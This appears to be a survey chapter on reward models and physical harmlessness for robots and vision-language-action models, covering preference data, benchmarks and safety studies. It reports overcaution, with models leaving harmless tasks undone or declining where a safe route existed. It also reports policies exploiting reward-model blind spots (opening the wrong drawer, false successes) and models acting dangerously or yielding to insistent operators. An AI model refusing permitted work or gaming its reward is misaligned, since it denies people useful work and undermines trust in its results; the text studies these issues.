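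The recordings also need a marked end point for the task, because operators often keep recording after the task ends. The researchers watched ten recordings from each collection and marked the usual end point. If end points varied too much within a collection, they used its recordings only for comparisons.

Robots' reward comes from the progress and success estimates, not from the preference output, which compares two videos directly instead of giving each a Bradley–Terry score. The comparisons still affect those estimates because all three outputs share one network.

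### Comparisons without raters

Liang and colleagues needed no new human judgements for these comparisons. A program built them from existing recordings in three ways:

- **Success against failure.** Two videos show attempts at the same task, and the successful one wins. If the collection includes progress scores, the higher score wins.
- **Right against wrong instruction.** Two videos show different tasks, and the program picks the instruction that belongs to one of them. That video wins, and the progress target for the other is 0 throughout.
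- **Forward against rewound.** The program plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that a cup already on the shelf comes off again. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversal.

These comparisons contain less information than a rater's choice. They show whether an attempt succeeded, which task it belonged to and which way time was running. They don't distinguish between two successful attempts at the same task, so they give no reason to prefer a robot that sets a bowl down gently to one that drops it from a height. The raters in the toast experiment noticed that one robot had used its fingers, and this method can't produce that kind of judgement.

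A person can also explain a choice, whereas if a program just labels a video "failed", the network must infer what went wrong. Hwang and colleagues added short reasons to comparisons and report that this doubled the performance of policies on new tasks.

People haven't disappeared from the process entirely. They recorded the demonstrations, and in one collection, RoboArena, they scored how far each robot had got.

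### Two ways to test a robot reward model

Researchers often evaluate reward models with value-order correlation, which measures how closely a model's progress estimates follow time in a video of a successful attempt. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf, and the model gives four successive frames scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The correlation between these scores and the frame numbers 1 to 4 is 0.87, where 1 is perfect. However, a model whose scores rose steadily with time would get a 1 whatever the robot did.

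Kendall's tau instead tests whether the model ranks different attempts correctly:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a reward model gives a final score of 0.3 to a video of a failure, 0.8 to a near miss and 0.7 to a success. It correctly ranks the failure lowest but ranks the near miss above the success. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A model that tracked only elapsed time and ended every video at 1 would produce only ties, so its tau would be 0.

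The difference between the two measures is clear in Liang and colleagues' test of what each part of the training contributed. They used recordings from three universities that were not in the training data:

| Training | Order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
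| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The last tau is 0.66 in the paper's text. Order correlation hardly changed, but the ability to rank attempts doubled. Even without recorded failures, comparisons with other tasks and rewound videos accounted for most of the improvement. Rewinding was the most useful of the three methods, and leaving it out lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48.

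Later work casts doubt on whether preferences are necessary. *RynnValue* (2026) trains on the time between moments in a video, without preferences between trajectories, and reports a tau of 0.70 on the same test, against 0.66 for Robometer. It differs from Robometer's progress-only version in several ways, such as shuffling the order of frames during training, so the preferences may have made up for weaknesses in how that version used time. The lead is small, and four of the six datasets in the test have only 24 to 36 trajectories each.

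### RoboReward and its benchmark

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) chose a simpler output, a single score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) for each finished attempt. In simulation, policies learned faster from a network that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

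Most of the researchers' recordings were successful demonstrations, so they created examples of failure by pairing the same videos with different instructions. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the video shows partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, and no progress towards cleaning the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the alternatives, and a smaller model wrote the new instructions. The researchers also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

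RoboRewardBench has 2,831 examples, each checked by a person. An average error of 1 means that the model's scores are off by one point on average, such as a 4 where the right score is 5.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| Robometer's method with RoboReward's data, 4 billion parameters | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 |
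| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how current ones would do. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it was used to help create the examples and to filter out those whose scores conflicted with its own assessment. The person checking each example also saw GPT-5 mini's explanation. Results varied widely between robots, and the best model's error ranged from 0.10 on one dataset to 1.39 on another.

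Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from different sources. The results give a direct measure of what is lost when no person judges:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the drawer task could be due to chance, but the gap on the monkey task is large. Both tasks have an obvious end state, which should make them easier for an automatic judge to assess.

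Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes were easy for a person to spot. In one video, the gripper missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a score of 5. When the researchers asked for a description, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It apparently described what usually happens instead of what the video showed.

### Forty-five minutes with a bowl

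Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm ran π0, a predecessor of π∗0.6, and succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers left π0 unchanged and trained a small network to choose the numbers, normally random, from which π0 builds each movement.

At each step, the robot's reward was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1. The total reward could not rise above 0 until the attempt succeeded, so the robot had nothing to gain from hovering near the end of the task. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, and a person only had to reset the scene. The success rate reached 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward replaced Robometer.

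RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. Of the 51 successes it reported during training, 45 were false. Robometer reported 18 successes, all real. In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but training with RoboReward did not improve it, because RoboReward counted corn dropped near the pot as correctly placed.

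The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts and this experiment used it to score attempts in progress. Liang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter version, which had the larger error on RoboRewardBench. But mistaking one object for another is a serious fault in any reward model, and a policy can exploit it.

### Vision-language models as raters

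A general vision-language model can also replace the human rater in the ordinary RLHF loop, as language models do in Constitutional AI. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, gives such a model two images and a description of the goal, asks which image is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. Liang and colleagues tested this question on GPT-5 mini, showing it the last frames of two attempts at the same task. It answered correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer, which compared whole videos. Differences in skill don't fully explain the gap, because a last frame can't show that a robot knocked something over on the way, and GPT-5 mini could also answer that it saw no difference.

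*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines rewards written as code with a vision-language model's preferences between videos. A language model writes several candidate reward functions from a description of the task. Earlier methods trained a policy with each candidate and kept the candidate whose policy completed the task most often. For hammering, this can favour a function that bases most of the reward on the nail, and the robot then learns to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. *CoRe* instead keeps the function that most often matches the vision-language model's preferences, which also avoids training a policy for every candidate.

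A second network learns from the same preferences to reward whatever the code misses, and the robot's reward is the sum of the code's output and the network's. The vision-language model also estimates how much each frame matters, since one choice between two videos doesn't show which moments decided it. Ni and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on ten simulated tasks and five real ones. The method avoids the hammer-handle problem only if the vision-language model detects it and prefers videos without it. Nobody wrote down that preference, whereas Constitutional AI at least had written principles.

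Other projects adapt models to the task of giving rewards. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains vision-language models to give rewards frame by frame, while *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to improve the model's instructions instead of training the model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that the same trajectory can receive contradictory rewards when only the wording of the instruction changes.

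Automatic judges still agree only moderately with people. On 1,000 examples with detailed human ratings, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.42 when its model scored attempts one at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. RoboReward's figures were 0.38 and 0.49. Both models did better at comparing than at scoring, and people also find comparing easier.

### Opening the wrong drawer

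When a dialogue reward model is over-optimised, quality usually falls while the reward keeps rising. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a form of over-optimisation that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, starting from a policy that succeeded 17% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time.

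| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer would appear to work if only success were measured. The increase in wrong-drawer failures also appeared on a physical arm running the simulation-trained policies. The failure rate rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer, but only to 10% with the simulator's check, across 120 trials for each.

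Robometer had passed the usual test of accuracy. Given one random success and one random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure is 54%, little better than guessing. Wrong drawers made up about 17% of failures, which implies a figure of about 91% for the rest (0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%). Most failures were attempts that achieved nothing, which are easy to recognise, so the overall figure was high even though Robometer could barely recognise wrong-drawer failures.

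Both outcomes then increased for the same reason. As in the objective behind DPO, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose successes and wrong drawers both score 0.8, other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.5:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 27% |
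| Other failure | 69% | 40% |

These scores are illustrative, but they show that a wrong outcome only has to outscore whatever it replaces, not the right outcome.

In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. After training, these errors had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and had not increased in the other two.

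The remedy is to redraw each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, then score the new version with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then looks the same as doing nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs no labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with camera footage.

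Robometer produced no false successes in the experiment with the bowl, but on the drawer task its success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73% of real successes. Telling a bowl from other objects is probably easier for a vision-language model than telling a middle drawer from an upper one.

### Whether better scores give better robots

Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how useful it will be. In three simulated tasks, the accuracy of different versions of a reward model correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on them. On the real arm, RoboReward also beat Gemini Robotics-ER both as a judge and as a source of rewards. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on two simulated tasks, where policies learned faster from versions of Robometer with a higher tau.

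This is reasonable evidence that a very inaccurate reward model trains bad policies, but weaker evidence for choosing between good reward models. The simulated study included an untrained model and early versions that had barely learned the task. Such a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to find. For chatbots, Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores above a modest level did little to predict how good the resulting policy would be.

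The robot benchmarks also give conflicting results. RoboReward's larger version is clearly more accurate than its smaller one on RoboRewardBench, but it ranks attempts slightly worse on Liang and colleagues' test, with a tau of 0.47 against the smaller version's 0.50.

Newer tests target particular weaknesses. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 tasks in which robots make mistakes and then ignore them, correct them or try to correct them and fail. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when a robot undid its work, and they struggled to recognise successful recoveries. In some cases the predicted value rose while a video played backwards. A robot trained on such a reward could learn to appear to fix a mistake without fixing it. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models need more recordings of bad behaviour, and tests the models against people's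 rankings of attempts by real robots.

A fixed benchmark can't include every mistake a new policy will make. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend testing the reward model on attempts by the policy that is about to be trained, with each kind of failure scored separately. The prediction from this check was right in all nine of their studies. However, someone must first identify each kind of failure, such as opening the wrong drawer.

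## Harmlessness for an agent with a body

Physical harmlessness is how well an agent avoids injuring people and animals or damaging property, whether by acting or by failing to act. A robot can fail at its task without hurting anyone, for example by opening the wrong drawer, and it can cause an injury while doing exactly what its user asked, for example by handing a knife to a toddler.

Harmlessness for an embodied agent has three parts: refusing instructions that are harmful in themselves, carrying out harmless instructions without doing damage, and noticing dangers that nobody mentioned. A chatbot's harmlessness training deals mostly with refusal.

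Suppose someone chopping onions asks a robot for a knife. The request is ordinary, so safety depends on how the robot moves the blade and offers the handle. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this handover with general-purpose models controlling a real arm. None of four leading models completed it safely. In some attempts, the arm took the knife well away from the person's hand without handing it over, and in many it never began the movement. In simulation, two of the same models had rarely declined tasks involving people.

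Suppose someone asks the robot to put a hot pan on the table while a small child is reaching over the edge. The instruction doesn't mention the child, so the robot has to notice the child on its own. It is already holding the pan, so it also needs somewhere safer to put it.

In an emergency, doing nothing can be harmful. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) bases one test question on a hospital report about a three-year-old with a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The robot has no request to refuse, and a robot that only avoids harmful actions would let the child swallow the pill.

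### From safe answers to safe actions

Language models that developers trained to decline harmful requests in conversation can now control robots. The argument that they will be harmless there too needs five premises:

1. The model recognises danger when someone describes it in words.
2. It also recognises danger that it has to see.
3. It acts on this knowledge while controlling a robot.
4. It still does so after engineers train it to output movements.
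5. An agent that declines dangerous requests is harmless.

There is good evidence that models can recognise danger described in text. Jindal and colleagues found that three leading models as of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92% of the time. Accuracy was lower on videos, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5, though the drop was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

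#### The same model, talking and acting

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven models on five unsafe instructions, such as putting a power bank in a pot of water. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they saw camera images and controlled a simulated robot's grippers. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 attempts.

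The most common reason was that the model misidentified an object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised a doll. But poor vision can't explain the whole drop in refusals, because the rate stayed at 18% in simulation even when the researchers listed the objects in the prompt. With the same list, models that only had to plan in words refused the power bank instruction in 68 of 70 samples, while models controlling the arm never refused it.

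Some models identified an object without working out what would happen to it. Models agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner in 174 physical runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, on three household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. While controlling a small robot arm, the model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other attempts failed because it moved clumsily. When Grover showed it the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times but agreed to all 15 harmless versions.

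The model therefore had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Harm came up in only 3 of the 464 steps in which it controlled the arm, and nearly all its caution was about its own movements. But Grover's question invites a safety judgement, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) separated some of these influences. It gave six models harmless instructions in dangerous scenes, such as a request to clear away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models received the same tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm.

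| Study | What it counted | In words | Controlling an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, seven models | Refusals of unsafe instructions | 73% | 19% |
| Grover, one model | Refusals of harmful instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Alt, three open-weight models | Dangerous actions | about 19% | about 83% |
| Alt, three closed-weight models | Dangerous actions | about 10% | about 8% |

In Alt's study, telling the model that it was the robot, instead of asking it to advise one, made no measurable difference to the rate of dangerous actions. The rate rose as later settings introduced images, robot commands, step-by-step control and the simulated arm. With only 11 tasks, the evidence for most of the individual changes is weak. In 73% of dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

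The closed-weight results appear to contradict the other two studies, which tested only closed models. GPT-6 Astra attempted all of Grover's harmful tasks, but acted dangerously in no more than 10% of episodes in any of Alt's settings. The two studies differed in their tasks and in how the model controlled the robot. Alt's robot had ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", and the model could speak to the operator or stop at any time. Grover's model had to work out the position of each joint, and its only way to give up was an option meant for unachievable goals.

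Alt suggests that developers of closed models may have trained them more broadly for use as agents. This can't be the full explanation, because Sun and colleagues found that every closed model they tested refused less often when controlling a robot. Whether a refusal carries over to robot control seems to depend on the control system as well as the model.

#### After training on movements

The models in these studies wrote commands for a robot. Vision-language-action models are further trained on recorded movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in safety, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. A robot that can hand over the toy should also be able to hand over the knife, so researchers won't mistake clumsiness for caution if it doesn't.

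Four models learned from safe demonstrations only. As they improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a physical arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, π0 succeeded at 46% of safe tasks and 40% of dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the baby, it succeeded at 89% of safe tasks and 82% of dangerous ones.

Even these completion rates understate the danger. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but came close to completing 61%, often failing because of a poor grip or a small misalignment.

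This shows that the trained policies don't refuse, but it doesn't show that movement training removed an earlier tendency to refuse. Text models provide some evidence that this can happen. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), even limited further training can weaken a model's refusals while the model still represents which requests are harmful. Chen and colleagues suspect that movement training similarly suppresses or bypasses what a model has learned about danger.

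The researchers could, however, teach refusal as a movement. A program generated demonstrations in which the robot began a dangerous task, approached the objects and then returned to its resting position. They mixed these in equal parts with safe demonstrations. On the physical arm, the completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the success rate for safe tasks hardly changed, at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures mostly involved tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked alike.

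### When refusal is a safe default

A robot that refuses a task before it moves usually leaves things as they were, which is safe unless somebody needs help. Once it is moving, refusing to continue has physical consequences too.

In one of Alt's tasks, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol can over a hob it has just switched off, and the operator tells it to put the can down in front of itself. Alt counts declining and telling a person as the safe response, but the can remains above a hot surface until somebody comes. A humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall, and one that lets go while helping someone out of a chair may cause the injury it was trying to avoid.

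Stopping is still the right response in many situations. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A better default for a moving body is the least dangerous state it can reach, which may mean backing away, setting something down or holding still. *LEASH*, the safety system designed by Zhu and colleagues, partly allows for this. One check can end a task before the robot starts. Later checks can only block a movement, such as opening the gripper, and the main model must then choose what to do next. The researchers limited the later checks because the model that performs them reasons less well, but the limit also suits a robot that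 can't safely let go of what it is holding.

The robot can also ask about an instruction instead of executing or rejecting it, and *CATWAY* (2026) considers how to choose among the three, given how serious the errors would be. Suppose executing a dangerous instruction has a loss of 100, refusing a safe one has a loss of 5, and asking has a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the instruction is dangerous, executing it has an expected loss of 100p and refusing it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). The robot should execute the instruction when p is below 1%, refuse when p is above 80%, and ask in between. In an emergency, the delay increases the loss from both asking and refusing, so the robot should accept more risk in acting.

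*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a broader reason for not relying on refusal. It argues that a chatbot can prevent harm by declining to write harmful text, whereas an agent does harm by using authority that the user never granted. It therefore recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and checking their actions outside the model. This argument fits an agent that deletes someone's files better than it fits household accidents, since putting a knife in a toy box is dangerous even if a parent has the right to do it.

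### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks turn known dangers into questions, so researchers can test whether a robot would prevent an accident without waiting for one to happen. The first version included real images that the researchers had altered to show something undesirable. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues had models write scenarios based on US hospital injury reports and on safety limits for robots.

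The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a rule. For the written scenarios, models must identify the likely injury and judge whether an action would make it more or less likely. For the videos, they must also identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The rules paired with the images concern the robot's task and body. For example, one robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both, and the model must point to the objects the robot may pick up.

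| Ability | Result for leading models in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from text | 92% correct on average |
| Judge an action's effect on safety | 74% correct |
| Find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Respect the robot's limits | The best model broke the rule 38.6% of the time |

The models did better on questions about injuries than on questions about what a particular body could safely do. The researchers then trained models to reason through the robot's limits before answering, and these outperformed all the leading models on such questions.

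Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers discarded cases where the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the benchmark's labels reliable, but it also removes the situations where reasonable people differ about how much risk to accept.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that directs a robot's movements. The model has to refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when uncertain. This comes closer to testing all three parts of physical harmlessness than a quiz about injuries does.

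Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports that the model complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, on which it is based. The company thus measures safe action and safe text separately. It also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

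### Robot constitutions

Constitutional AI used written principles to train a chatbot, and robots can have them too. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, describes a way to write these principles from examples of undesirable situations. A model proposes rules to prevent the situations and summarises the rules into a constitution. An automatic process then amends the constitution, partly by generating variations on each situation, and the rules tend to become more general. People can read and correct the result.

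A long list of rules creates a practical problem because few of them apply in any one scene. For example, a rule about hot oil is irrelevant to folding towels. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) therefore keeps the rules separate from the planner and selects the applicable ones before the robot plans. A second model inspects the plan, proposes corrections and can add rules. The robot's safety then depends on selecting the right rules as well as writing them.

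Zhu and colleagues tested a written safety policy together with automatic checks on the task, each action and certain irreversible operations. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm or came close to it in 11.2% of runs without these safeguards and in none of 276 runs with them. Its safe success rate rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same rate of harm or near-harm fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because the model sometimes appeared not to follow the policy. Zhu and colleagues always tested the policy and the checks together, so the results don't show the effect of the policy alone.

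### Limiting a cost

Developers can also train for safety directly. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision or breakage, but penalties are hard to set. SafeVLA, a 2025 method for vision-language-action models, uses constrained learning, which keeps the cost separate from the reward. The general objective is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the most cost the designer will allow. Training usually turns this into

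L = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The policy learns to increase L, while λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. Training therefore sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can clear a table quickly, with 90% success and 0.30 breakages per attempt, or carefully, with 80% success and 0.05 breakages. If success earns 1 point and each breakage loses 0.5, the careful method scores higher, at 0.775 to 0.75. If a designer later doubles the reward for success, the quick method scores higher, at 1.65 to 1.575, although breakages are no less serious. If the designer instead limits breakages to an average of 0.10 per attempt, the best policy is the same under either reward. It uses the quick method in 20% of attempts and the careful one in the rest, which gives 82% success.

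But the limit applies to an average. One breakage in every ten attempts may be acceptable for cups, but the same rate is plainly unacceptable for burns to a child. *VLSA* (2025) makes a related criticism of SafeVLA, that safety training improves a robot's behaviour but doesn't enforce any boundary when the robot is running. It proposes a separate layer that applies explicit physical constraints during use.

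*ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training instead. It estimates the set of situations from which the robot can still stay safe, and trains the robot to pursue reward inside that set and focus on recovery near its edge. On five benchmarks, it reports 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. A vision-language model scores safety using a rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand.

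A robot can do damage while it learns, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives as one reason preference training is harder for robots than for chatbots. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of the danger by training the robot inside a model that predicts future video and the risk of collision. The robot can then make its mistakes inside the model, provided that the predictions include the accidents that matter.

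### Human judgement and the cost of caution

People contribute less to this training than they do to RLHF for chatbots. A program generated HazardArena's refusals, and a model supplied ShieldVLA's safety scores. Neither method depends on raters to choose the safer of two behaviours. Raters could still judge care separately, as they did hygiene in the toast experiment. Human judgement matters more in testing, where people labelled the ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios and judged the outcomes of Zhu and colleagues' trials. Designers also decide what counts as a cost and how much of it to allow.

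Embodied agents also face the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Alt gave models harmless versions of the dangerous tasks, such as one with a wooden spoon in place of the knife. When controlling the simulated arm, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of these harmless tasks undone, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. But the two GPT models rarely acted dangerously. Every model either took a dangerous action in at least a quarter of hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of harmless tasks undone.

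These figures exaggerate overcaution somewhat. Of the unfinished harmless tasks, 37% followed a failed robot command. Stopping to ask where to pour waste also counted as leaving a task undone, though in a hospital that might be the right question. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) counts an unnecessary request for confirmation as partial compliance, and only an explicit refusal of a harmless instruction as over-refusal.

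Models also gave in to the operator at the expense of safety. When a model declined one of Alt's dangerous tasks, the operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models gave way in 10% of these episodes in chat and 22% when they controlled the robot step by step, usually at the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 rarely followed the original dangerous instruction but often gave way when the operator insisted, while the GPT models never gave way after declining.

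Some of this conflict is avoidable. When Alt added a safe way to complete the task, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, dangerous actions in step-by-step control fell from 40% to 25%. Yet models took the safe route in only 29% of these episodes. The GPT models declined 84% of the time, when they should have looked for another way to help. Chen and colleagues' refusal training also made robots much safer without making them less capable on average. But any robot useful in a kitchen will still pose some risk, because it has to carry things that are sharp, hot or heavy.
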